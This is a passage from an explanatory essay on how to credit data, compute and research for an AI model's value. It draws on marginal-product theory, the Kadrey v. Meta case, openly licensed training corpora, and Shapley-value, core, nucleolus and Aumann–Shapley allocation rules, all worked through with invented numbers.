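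In one version of their formula, Wang and colleagues similarly give no share to text and pictures that are out of copyright, and measure contributions against a model trained only on that material. They note that owners could exploit this by slipping uncopyrighted or AI-generated pictures into their collections to earn royalties on them.

### Better data or better research?

People can agree on who did the work but disagree on what to call it. AI developers need much less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. People usually call this "algorithmic progress", which suggests that researchers keep finding better methods, but an article in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the reduction may come from better data. The article gives its author's views, not the organization's.

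The author's best guess is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain. It's hard to see how the differences between the two designs could account for a gain that large. Over the same period, developers moved from messy web text to heavily filtered text, much of it written by AI models. The author, drawing on the researcher Beren Millidge, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

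The spending shows that developers think better data is valuable, but as with compute, it doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, provides more direct evidence. DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The author is still not convinced that better data explains enough of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. A few older inventions that help more as training runs get larger could also explain it. But models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and the author thinks better data explains that more easily. It seems likely that data deserves much of the credit that usually goes to algorithms, though nobody can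 yet reliably measure how much.

If a researcher writes a program that removes spam from the training text, the data improves without any new writing from authors. We could list the filtering as research, as data or as a separate claimant. Under some allocation rules, splitting one claimant into two changes what all the others receive. The choice is easier to defend if the developer makes it before anyone knows how much the filter improved the model.

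Listing annotators as both labor and data would count one loss twice, because training a model without the annotators is the same experiment as training it without their answers. The choice of category still matters because companies usually pay for labor once, by the hour or the task, while data suppliers can ask for a royalty for as long as the model sells. A lawyer who grades answers for $400 an hour and a legal publisher that licenses its archive may improve a model in much the same way, but only the publisher is likely to have anything it can withdraw when the contract ends.

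### Claims that pass from one model to the next

The 3% figure for DistilBERT leaves out the compute that went into BERT, the model DistilBERT was made to copy. If BERT deserves some of the credit for DistilBERT, the people who wrote BERT's training text arguably deserve a share of that credit. For example, if an original model accounts for 40% of a copy's value, and data accounts for 30% of the original's value, data suppliers would be due 12% of the copy's value through the original, even if the copy's developer never saw their text.

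AI systems that do research lengthen the chain of claimants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or having AI improve its own successors, as Anthropic's core business plan. The simplest approach is to treat the AI as the developer's tool, like a microscope, and credit the developer with the AI's research. But the developer made that tool from other people's text, so those people could object.

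Suppose data is responsible for 30% of the value of each model in a long series, compute for 40% and research for 30%, and each model does half of the research on the next. That half is worth 15% of the new model's value. If we pass it back to the previous model and divide it in the same proportions, data gets its direct 30%, plus 30% of the 15%, plus 30% of 15% of the 15%, and so on. The total is 0.30 / (1 − 0.15), or about 35%. Compute ends up with 47% and human researchers with 18%. If AI did all the research, data would get 43% and compute 57%. People who wrote old text would get a larger percentage as AI did more of the research, without having done anything new. Some people will think that's fair, and others will think it refutes the idea of passing credit back.

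Users can be suppliers too. When a developer trains on its users' conversations, a user who corrects a wrong answer does unpaid work that annotators are paid to do, and Shi and colleagues include users' prompts in their list. Users in the example pay $160 million for something worth $400 million to them, which could count as compensation, but those who benefit most aren't necessarily the ones whose corrections helped. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Their money is part of the total, but few people would want to include them among the claimants.

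## Paying each input what would be lost without it

In the hypothetical $100 million model, paying each input everything that would be lost without it would cost $210 million. Late nineteenth-century economists had a more careful version of this idea, which considered removing only a little of each input. The value lost per unit removed is the input's marginal product, and under their approach every unit of that input is paid that amount.

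Suppose a developer uses 1,000 identical chips, and removing one would lower the model's value by $40,000. Any chip could be the one removed, so the developer pays $40,000 for each, or $40 million in total. Removing all the chips could lower the value by much more, say $80 million, because the first few hundred chips usually add more value than the last few hundred.

The American economist John Bates Clark argued that competition pushes pay toward this level, since a firm that paid workers less than they added would lose them to a rival. He also thought the result was fair, because people received what they produced. In *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894), the British economist Philip Wicksteed examined whether the payments add up to the value of the product if everyone is paid this way.

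### When the payments add up

Let the model's value be Y = F(D, C, R), where D, C and R are the amounts of data, compute and research and F is any smooth formula that turns them into value. Suppose also that returns to scale are constant, which means that multiplying all three amounts by some number t multiplies the value by t:

F(tD, tC, tR) = t × F(D, C, R)

Now let t grow slightly from 1. The right side grows at the rate Y. On the left side, data grows at the rate D, and each extra unit adds data's marginal product, MP(D). Compute and research work the same way. Since the two sides are always equal, they must grow at the same rate:

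D × MP(D) + C × MP(C) + R × MP(R) = Y

The left side is the total payment to the three inputs and the right side is the value to be divided, so the payments add up to exactly that value. This is a case of a theorem by Leonhard Euler. If multiplying the inputs by t instead multiplies the value by t^k, the same steps give total payments of k × Y. The payments then exceed the value when k is above 1 (increasing returns) and fall short of it when k is below 1.

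The economist J. A. Hobson objected that nobody could separate individual contributions and that trying would count value twice. According to *Economic essays*, Wicksteed and C. W. Cobb disproved this mathematically, but only on the assumption that output grows in proportion to the inputs. Without that assumption, value can still be counted twice.

For example, suppose a model's value is Y = D^0.3 × C^0.4 × R^0.3, where D is data, C is compute and R is research. The exponents add up to 1, so returns to scale are constant. Data's marginal product is 0.3 × Y / D, and paying that for each of the D units comes to 0.3 × Y. If the model is worth $100 million, data therefore receives $30 million, compute $40 million and research $30 million.

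Now suppose research matters more, and Y = D^0.3 × C^0.4 × R^0.6. Doubling all the inputs multiplies the value by 2^1.3, or about 2.46. The payments are $30 million, $40 million and $60 million, which total 130% of the model's value. Each figure is correct, but a developer who paid all three would lose $30 million.

The developer could divide every payment by 1.3, giving data $23 million, compute $31 million and research $46 million, for a total of $100 million. However, each input would then be paid less than its last unit adds, and the reason for using marginal products was to match pay to what the last unit adds.

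### Inputs that nobody uses up

AI is prone to this problem because methods and copied data are non-rival. A company needs about twice as many chips to serve twice as many customers, but it doesn't need to collect its training text again or rediscover its training methods. If doubling the chips and staff doubles the output, then doubling the data and methods as well must more than double it, provided the extra data and methods help at all. Paul Romer made this argument about ideas in 1990, and *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) extended it to data.

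In Jones and Tonetti's simplest model, a firm's output is D^η × L, where D is data, L is labor and the exponent η (eta) measures how much data matters. Doubling labor doubles output, even with the same data, so paying workers their marginal product uses up all the output. If η is 0.3, paying for data at its marginal product would take another 30%, for a total of 130%. Their example is self-driving cars, where the same data can train software for one car or for a million.

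Driving those cars also generates new data. If every firm expands its labor by 1%, the extra driving improves the software, and output rises by 1/(1 − η) percent. When η is 0.3, output rises by about 1.43%, so labor alone would be owed about 143% of output if it got credit for the data it helped to create.

Since a firm can't pay out more than it earns, some inputs must get less than their marginal product, and ownership partly determines which ones. A lab can keep a method secret and charge for its use, but the author of a published method can't. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms that own data may hoard it because they fear rivals will use it to displace them. When consumers own the data, they sell it to many firms, and the result is close to the best outcome for society in a broad range of numerical examples.

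None of this proves that a particular AI model has increasing returns. The exponents that gave 130% are invented, and real ones could give 90%. The argument for increasing returns is strongest for serving more customers with a finished model and weaker for training, where adding compute to the same data and methods eventually brings smaller improvements. Jones and Tonetti also mention work by Farboodi and Veldkamp, who think the returns to data are bounded because data helps reduce forecast errors.

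### What a marginal product leaves out

Even with constant returns, someone has to find out what the marginal products are. In Alchian and Demsetz's 1972 example, two men lift cargo into a truck, and the total weight they load in a day doesn't show how much either man added. Alchian and Demsetz thought firms existed partly to deal with this problem, by having someone watch how hard people work and keep whatever is left after paying them. An AI company similarly pays staff and suppliers agreed amounts and leaves the rest to its owners, which it can do without measuring anyone's product. It can test how much some of the text matters by training a small model without it, but it has no comparable way to test what one of its engineers added over the past year.

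Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection in *Just Deserts* (1982), which applies even when the marginal products are known. He argued that a marginal product measures how output would change with a little more or less of an input, not how much of the total that input produced. In the second formula above, doubling the developer's compute lowers the marginal product of each chip by about a third. The original chips still do the same calculations, so it would be odd to say that each now produces a third less of the model.

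I find no good answer to this on Clark's side.

 

Clark's argument about fairness works only if the payment equals what a person made, but the theory establishes only what the last unit added. A further argument is also needed to show that a chip's owner deserves what the chip adds.

### Replacing an input instead of removing it

Both the loss from removing an input and its marginal product depend on the baseline, which is what the developer is assumed to use instead. The invented model lost $60 million without its licensed data because the developer fell back on free data, and the loss would be different with another fallback.

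| Used instead of the licensed data | Model's value ($ million, invented) | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No text at all | 0 | 100 |
| Free data only | 40 | 60 |
| A large openly licensed collection | 75 | 25 |
| A rival publisher's archive | 95 | 5 |

A developer deciding what to pay for data should use the best available alternative as the baseline and include what that alternative costs. If the rival archive costs $10 million more than the licensed data, losing the licensed data would cost the developer $15 million in all. But this baseline is a strange measure of what writers contributed. When a rival publisher digitizes its archive, the first publisher's contribution falls from $25 million to $5 million, although its writers' work hasn't changed.

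In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a court also had to choose a baseline, although it was measuring harm to authors rather than their contribution to a model. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on that claim, largely because the authors had no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would hurt their sales. The court said the right comparison was with "a world where LLMs weren't trained on copyrighted books", not a world without large language models. It presumed that a model trained only on public-domain books would lag significantly behind.

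### One book or all of them

Meta's expert witness estimated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which the expert called "no different from noise". Meta's lawyers argued that none of the authors' works had economic value "individually, as training data", according to Futurism's *Book Worms*.

An effect too small to measure can still matter when there are many books. If each of 10,000 books raised a test score by 0.0005 points, no single book's effect could be distinguished from noise, but together they would add 5 points. If the books are substitutes for one another, removing all of them would lower the score by more than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

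Meta's own experiments measured the effect of groups of books. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's performance on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, by 4.5%, while adding fiction alone improved it by 6%, according to court documents reported by dev.ua. The gain on another test, SIQA, was 5.5%. Taken literally, the BoolQ results mean that the science and technology books made the model worse at that test, though the difference could be noise or a result of the mix of text. All these gains are much larger than the effect the expert found for one book.

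Nick Vincent, in a 2025 post about the 0.06% figure, argues that no purely technical method can settle how large the group should be, and that for a market or a lawsuit the answer depends on how well creators can organize and bargain together. He would measure the value of data from whole firms, interest groups or economic sectors. This makes sense for a negotiation, since a union that can withdraw 100,000 books threatens a bigger loss than one novelist. But it means the value credited to a novel can rise when its author joins a union.

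Both sides in the Meta case wanted the books to be valuable for one argument and dispensable for another. Meta's lawyers called individual books worthless as training data, but a Meta employee had written that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The authors wanted payment for their books, but their lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) that piracy had made Meta's models only "marginally better" than some competitors'. They were responding to the claim that there was no other way to train such models, and noted that Meta had built some without LibGen, the pirate library it used.

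The choice of test matters as much as the size of the group. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) asked models to fill in a missing name in passages from books that were and weren't in Books3, a pirated collection. Being in Books3 raised performance by roughly 21% to 23% in some models, and by more for less popular books, which have fewer substitutes. The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this is a very narrow definition of performance. That seems right if the question is how good the model is overall, because a book can greatly help a model answer questions about that book and still make almost no difference to its score on a general benchmark.

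### Models trained on open text

A more direct way to measure what copyrighted text adds is to train models without it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on two trillion.

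On more than half of the benchmarks, the model from the smaller training run beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. It did especially well on coding and tests of academic knowledge, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. Personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports help most with HellaSwag, and the Common Pile has little of these.

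Unlicensed text may still add something. The rival models date from 2023 and 2024, so Comma may have benefited from better methods as well as from its data. In a fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained smaller models in the same way on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web text, came first on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model was best on two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and ARC. On this evidence, replacing unlicensed web text with open text hurts performance on some tasks but not others, at least in small models.

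The loss may grow with the size of the training run. To reach two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to 16 times, and they expect that much repetition to bring diminishing returns. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most benchmarks. That comparison can't separate the effects of more text and more compute, but a developer with enough compute for 36 trillion tokens has more use for extra text than one with enough for one trillion.

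The baseline also depends on how people define "openly licensed." The Common Pile includes material whose license requires adaptations to carry the same license, such as posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection built mainly for Dutch, excludes such text because a model trained on it might have to carry that license too. KL3M, an older collection with a similar exclusion, consists almost entirely of government documents, and the model trained on it did worse than the Common Pile model on every benchmark in the controlled test. A stricter definition of "open" can therefore make the excluded text look more valuable.

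Copyrighted text is probably harder to replace for German models than for English ones. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than a sixth of what the smaller Comma run used.

### What marginal products are good for

Marginal products are still the right numbers for deciding what to buy next, as Sen accepted. Take the formula whose payments came to 130%, and suppose the developer of the $100 million model has spent $20 million each on data, compute and research, at fixed prices. Spending 1% more on any one of them costs $200,000 and adds about $300,000 of value for data, $400,000 for compute and $600,000 for research, so the developer should spend its next dollar on research.

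If the budget is fixed at $60 million, the developer should move money toward research until an extra dollar adds the same value whether it is spent on data, compute or research. That happens at about $14 million for data, $18 million for compute and $28 million for research. This rule for dividing the budget works even though marginal-product payments would add up to more than the model's total value.

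Meta first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether training on the books was worthwhile, and planned to license them or similar works if it was. In spring 2023, after failing to get licenses, it decided to use the pirated copies. Kandpal and colleagues likewise trained a separate small model on each of their larger sources, then used more text from the sources whose models did well. They also tried removing a set of practice tasks, which made little difference except on the HellaSwag benchmark.

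Such results apply only near the conditions of the test. A data source that adds little to a model trained on one trillion tokens may add much more when the developer has enough compute for ten trillion and is running out of new text, so the developer has to measure again as training scales up.

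## The Shapley value and its rivals

Marginal-product payments are guaranteed to add up to a model's value only when returns to scale are constant. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to average marginal contributions so that they always add up. If the inputs arrive one at a time and the developer pays each for what it adds on arrival, an input's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this as a participant's expected worth to "a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any group of participants. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, called it the "combinatoric version of marginal analysis", because it measures what an input adds to every combination of the others, not just to the finished product.

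### Four axioms and a formula

Shapley started from conditions that a good rule should meet, rather than from random orders, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In what follows, v(S) is the worth of a group S, N is the group of all inputs, and φ_i(v) is the share of input i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the total | Sum of all φ_i(v) = v(N) |
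| Symmetry | Two inputs that add the same to every group get the same | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i or j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v) |
| Null player | An input that never adds anything gets nothing | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i(v) = 0 |
| Additivity | If two worth functions are added together, so are the shares | φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) |

Some authors count three axioms, as Callen did when he applied them to depreciation. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three because it combines efficiency and null player into one axiom.

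The only rule that satisfies all four is:

φ_i(v) = sum over every group S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs and s is the number in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three inputs, that fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains just one other input, and 1/3 when S contains both. The second bracket is what i adds to S.

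In the $100 million model, data adds nothing by itself, $30 million to compute, $20 million to research and $60 million to both together. Its share is therefore 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 20 + 1/3 × 60, or $28.3 million. Averaging what data adds across all six orders in which the three inputs can be combined gives the same answer.

| Order of joining | Data ($ million) | Compute | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
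| Data, compute, research | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Data, research, compute | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Compute, data, research | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Compute, research, data | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Research, data, compute | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Research, compute, data | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 28.3 | 38.3 | 33.3 |

The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The number of orders rises from six for three inputs to more than 3.6 million for ten, so methods such as Data Shapley, which applies the formula to training examples, have to estimate the average from a sample of orders.

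The Shapley value splits what each pair produces equally between its two members, and the remaining 10 equally among all three inputs, which gives a quicker way to calculate it. Data gets half of the 30 it produces with compute, half of the 20 it produces with research and a third of the 10, which again comes to 28.3.

Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, defends the Shapley value mainly by appealing to equal splitting. He proves that any worth function can be rewritten as a list of shared facilities, each with a cost or benefit and a set of users, and that splitting each cost or benefit equally among the facility's users always gives the Shapley value. He put the facilities problem to high school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians, and they always chose the equal split. But his problem assumes that a facility's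 users are identical, and the owners of data and compute would argue about whether the two have equal claims on the 30 they produce together.

The Shapley value can also be seen as a repair of the idea that each input should be paid what would be lost without it. *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart 1990) describes a version that Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell worked out. They give every group a number, called its potential, so that the losses in potential from removing each member separately add up to the group's worth. In the example, each input alone has a potential of 0. Data and compute together are worth 30, and removing either loses the pair's whole potential, so that potential must be 15. The same reasoning gives 10 for data and research and 20 for compute and research. If all three inputs together have a potential of P, the losses are P − 20 for data, P − 10 for compute and P − 15 for research.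 These must add up to 100, the worth of all three, so P is 48.3. The losses are then 28.3, 38.3 and 33.3, the same as the Shapley values.

### What a group could get by leaving

Unlike the Shapley value, the core guarantees that everyone will want to take part, because it consists of all the divisions in which no group gets less than it could produce alone. Compute and research could produce 40 without the licensed data, so they must get at least 40 of the total 100, which leaves at most 60 for data. In the same way, compute can get at most 80 and research at most 70. Every division of the 100 within these limits that gives nobody less than zero is in the core.

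Data's share can therefore be anything from 0 to 60. The core allows a share of 0, even though removing the data would reduce the model's value by 60, because data alone produces nothing and its owner could not do better by leaving. When inputs depend heavily on one another, the core rules out very few divisions.

The core sometimes excludes nearly every division. de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, describe three musicians who can earn $900 as a trio. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400, while nobody can earn anything alone. In the core, the third musician can get at most $100, the second at most $300 and the first at most $500. These limits add up to exactly $900, so the core contains only that division.

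The Shapley value gives the musicians $400, $300 and $200. The first two get $700 together but could earn $800 without the third, so a rule that satisfies all four axioms can still give people a reason to leave. If the trio earned only $850, the core would be empty and every division would give some pair a reason to leave.

Shubik suggests using the core as a floor for what groups can demand and the Shapley value as a "fair" division, especially when it lies in the core, as it does in the AI example. He warns that the core may not exist in many practical problems. Of the four types of problem he considers, he expects it to exist only in mergers, joint ventures and cartels.

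The nucleolus also gives a single answer. A group's surplus is what its members receive minus what the group could produce on its own. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, if data gets d, its surplus is d and the surplus of compute and research together is (100 − d) − 40, or 60 − d. The smaller of these two is largest when they are equal, at d = 30. By the same reasoning, compute and research get 35 each of the remaining 70. Every other group then has a surplus of at least 35.

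This protects whichever group is closest to leaving, which makes sense in a negotiation but is less convincing as a measure of contribution. Suppose that data and research could produce 30 without the developer's compute, instead of 20. Compute's Shapley value would then be 35. If they could produce nothing without it, compute's Shapley value would be 45. The nucleolus would be 30, 35 and 35 in both cases, because that pair is never the one closest to leaving. Nimrod Megiddo discovered in 1974 that, in some larger games, a participant's share under the nucleolus can fall when the total rises and nothing else changes. A supplier's royalty could therefore go down because the model sold better, which would be hard to justify to the supplier.

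### Are the axioms about fairness?

Efficiency is mostly an accounting requirement that the shares add up to the total. A developer dividing a fixed royalty pool can't pay out more than the pool, and if it pays out less, someone has to decide who keeps the rest.

Symmetry is more plausibly about fairness, since it rules out favoritism between inputs that add the same. But only what they add counts. If a union of 10,000 writers and the owner of one data center added the same to every group, they would get equal shares, regardless of how many people were behind each or what each cost. Some people prefer to weight the inputs, and Shapley later proposed a weighted version for sharing expenses. If data had twice the weight of compute or research, it would get two-thirds of what it produces with either one and half of the 10 that requires all three, for a total of 38.3.

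Many people, at least in the laboratory, reject the null-player axiom, under which those who contribute nothing are paid nothing. De Clippel and Rozen told impartial participants what each pair in a group of three other people was worth, and what all three were worth together, then asked them to divide money among the three. The choices were broadly consistent with symmetry and additivity, but participants gave money even to someone who added nothing to any group. On average, their divisions were a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value, with a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value.

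When the experimenters replaced abstract baskets of objects with a story about musicians, the weight on the Shapley value was about 50% larger. At that weight, the trio above would get roughly $355, $300 and $245. People seem to care about how much difference each person makes, but not only about that. This matters to anyone who defends the Shapley value by saying its axioms are obvious.

Additivity is the most disputed axiom, and its connection to fairness is hard to see at first. Another rule divides the value in proportion to what would be lost without each input. In the running example, the losses are 60 for data, 80 for compute and 70 for research, so their shares are 28.6, 38.1 and 33.3, all within half a point of the Shapley values. The rule meets the first three axioms here and fails only additivity.

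To see the failure, suppose a developer sells one model in two markets. Chat is worth 60 and needs data and compute but no research. Coding is worth 40 and needs all three.

If the developer divides each market's value separately under the proportional rule, research gets nothing from chat and a third of the 40 from coding, or 13.3. If it combines the markets first, the losses are 100 for data, 100 for compute and 40 for research, so research gets 40/240 of the 100, or 16.7. The developer could therefore cut the researchers' pay by dividing the value of each market separately. Under the Shapley value, research gets 13.3 either way.

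That is a good practical reason for additivity, because it closes off a way to manipulate the shares, but it doesn't explain why 13.3 is fairer than 16.7. Hart notes another interpretation, in which a coin toss will decide which of two games people play, so the value of taking part should be the average of the two games' values. This is reasonable for someone valuing a prospect who doesn't mind risk. It has less force when the revenue has already arrived and people are arguing over who should get it.

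*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982, revised version published 1985) avoids the problem by replacing additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if an input adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large as in the second. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

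Young's condition implies that an input's share can depend only on its own marginal contributions, and a small example shows how additivity then follows without being assumed. Suppose data and compute produce 30 together, data and research produce 20 together, and nothing else adds value, so the total is 50. Research adds exactly what it would add if the 30 didn't exist. In that simpler game, compute adds nothing and gets nothing, while data and research are symmetric and get 10 each, so research must get 10 in the full game too. By the same argument, compute must get 15. The shares have to add up to 50, so data gets 25, which is the sum of its shares in the two simpler games.

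The principle that an input's share should depend on what it adds is a better foundation than additivity for someone who thinks pay should reflect contribution, because people might argue for it in its own right. But it rules out giving anything to an input that adds nothing, though de Clippel and Rozen's participants were willing to do so. It also assumes that the list of inputs is fixed.

### Inputs that come in small amounts

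Treating all compute as one participant is a simplification, since developers buy compute by the hour and text by the word. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extends the Shapley value to games with a continuum of participants, each too small to matter alone.

Suppose that every hour of chip time, every word of text and every hour of research is a separate participant, and that they join in random order. When a tenth of them have joined, the group will contain almost exactly a tenth of each input, just as a large random sample of voters resembles the electorate. The next hour of chip time therefore adds its marginal product in a model built at a tenth of full scale. Averaging this over every scale from zero to full size gives the Aumann–Shapley price:

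price of data = ∫₀¹ MP_D(tD, tC, tR) dt

Here MP_D is data's marginal product and t is the scale. Multiplying the price by the amount of data gives data's total payment. The payments for all inputs add up to the model's value, provided that a model with no inputs is worth nothing.

In the formula whose marginal-product payments came to 130%, Y = D^0.3 × C^0.4 × R^0.6, each marginal product at scale t is t^0.3 times its value at full scale. The average of t^0.3 between 0 and 1 is 1/1.3, so every payment is multiplied by that factor. Data, compute and research get 23%, 31% and 46%, the same as when the developer cut every payment in proportion, but averaging gives a reason for the cut. For formulas in which returns change with scale, the correction can be larger for some inputs than for others.

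With constant returns, scale doesn't affect marginal products, so Aumann–Shapley prices equal them. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) proves that if groups also never lose by combining, the Shapley value is the only division in the core. This is the best case for Clark's theory of pay, because paying marginal products, averaging over all orders and ensuring that no group wants to leave all give the same division. It requires many small owners and constant returns, and AI developers may have neither.

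According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan applied the theory of these prices to telephone rates in 1978, and others then restated the axioms purely as conditions on prices and costs.

The ordinary Shapley value gives a very different answer for the same formula if data, compute and research are each either fully present or absent, and "absent" means zero. Removing any one then makes the product zero, so each input gets a third, and the exponents that made research twice as important as data have no effect. If "absent" instead means cut to a tenth of the usual amount, data gets about 25% of the value above that starting point, compute 32% and research 43%, which is much closer to the Aumann–Shapley result.

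Equal thirds would make sense if one company controlled all the data, another all the chips and a third all the methods, because each could stop the project. A split of 23%, 31% and 46% makes more sense when each input is spread among thousands of suppliers, none of whom can stop the project. The technology is the same in both cases, and the shares differ only because the suppliers' power to withhold inputs differs.

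### Splitting, copying and grouping

Ownership can change the shares even when nobody withholds anything. Suppose the licensed data in the running example belongs to two owners instead of one.

| Owners of the data | Data, total ($ million) | Compute | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28.3 | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| Two, and the model needs both halves | 38.3 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| Two, and either half is enough | 18.3 | 44.2 | 37.5 |

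When the model needs both halves, the data becomes useful only when the second half arrives. By then compute and research are more likely to be there already, so the data adds more. When either half is enough, the data becomes useful as soon as the first half arrives, often before compute and research are there. As the number of owners grows, data's total approaches 60 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though the text and the model haven't changed.

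A similar thing happens with costs. In an example from *Understanding Shapley values with Venn diagrams*, three people share a cost of $17. Under the Shapley value, Alice pays $5.50, Bob $6.50 and Charlie $5. If Alice and Bob count as one person, they pay $9.50 together instead of $12, and Charlie pays $7.50 without having done anything differently.

Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, finds that merging two participants doesn't change anyone else's share if the two never gain from working together, whatever group they are in. Two archives that serve unrelated products might meet this condition, but two halves of a training set probably don't, because they either reinforce or duplicate each other.

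Shubik points out that when a company models itself as a game, its management decides how many players there are. An AI developer that wanted to pay less for data could treat interchangeable suppliers as separate players and indispensable ones as a single player. Suppliers can also manipulate the count by registering under several names.

Suppose two sellers offer identical data, and a buyer gains 100 from having either set. The Shapley value gives each seller 50. If one of them registers a copy as a third seller, each registration gets 33.3, so that seller collects 66.7. Copying a file costs nothing, so the other seller would soon do the same.

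Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar proposed a remedy in *A Marketplace for Data* (2019). They multiply each seller's Shapley value by e^(−λ × total similarity), where total similarity measures how similar the seller's data is to everyone else's and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is the logarithm of 2 and identical data has a similarity of 1, each additional identical dataset halves a seller's payment. The two honest sellers then get 25 each. If one registers a copy, each registration gets a quarter of 33.3, or 8.3, so the copier earns 16.7 instead of 25.

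The penalty removes the financial reason to copy, but it also reduces payments to honest sellers with similar data, because the rule treats a copied dataset the same as one that happens to resemble it. Those sellers receive only half of the 100 between them, so the rule gives up efficiency. A seller could also still copy out of spite, since the copier would lose 8.3 and the honest rival 16.7.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, deals with the problem by first putting participants into groups. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Each group then gets in total what it would get as a single participant, which leaves only the division among its members. If the two data owners form a group, they get 28.3 between them, or 14.2 each, whether the model needs both halves or only one. If a seller and its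 copy form a group, they get 50 together, so the copy earns nothing extra.

This works only if whoever runs the scheme knows which registrations belong together. Payouts also depend heavily on how the groups are chosen. Two owners who each hold an indispensable half lose $10 million when the developer puts them in one group, and they could fairly object to losing so much because they share a line of business.

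### Data, base models and tuning in one game

*Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024) proposes splitting the income from AI-generated pictures between artists and the image model Stable Diffusion. It would divide the income each time someone generates a picture, because nobody knows during training which data will be in demand. For a picture of a space shuttle in the style of Van Gogh, the model would get a large part of the income, because Van Gogh never painted spacecraft. If a picture nearly duplicated a training image, the artist would get all of the income.

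Shi and colleagues extended this in June 2026 to longer chains of contributors. In their example, one person fine-tunes a base model on a set of pictures, another merges several tuned models, and a third writes the prompt. Their framework, AME, uses CLIP, a model that compares what images depict, to score each combination of contributors by how closely its pictures resemble the finished one. It then calculates Shapley values at every stage and combines them, giving somewhat less weight to contributions further back in the chain.

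AME also changes the Shapley formula. CLIP gives even unrelated pictures some similarity, so weak contributors can earn credit by adding a little to small groups. If a contributor scores below a threshold alone, AME cuts the weight of the contributor's additions to groups of one or two to about 1%. Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms, so any such change must break at least one. Within a stage, AME still treats equals equally, gives nothing to contributors who add nothing, and rescales the shares to add up, so it breaks additivity.

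To test the result, Shi and colleagues showed 100 volunteers the finished pictures and samples of what each contributor had supplied. One picture had almost no trace of claymation style, although a claymation model was part of the chain. At that stage, the claymation model received 5% of the credit under the ordinary Shapley value, 1.2% under AME and 1% from the volunteers. Across the whole chain, AME's ranking also correlated more closely with the volunteers' ranking (0.84) than the ordinary Shapley value's did (0.72).

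That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues chose AME's penalties and discounts to best fit human judgments. Agreement on new pictures with new raters would be stronger evidence. Also, volunteers who compare pictures judge visible influence, which may have little to do with how much work a contributor did or whether the picture could have been made without them.

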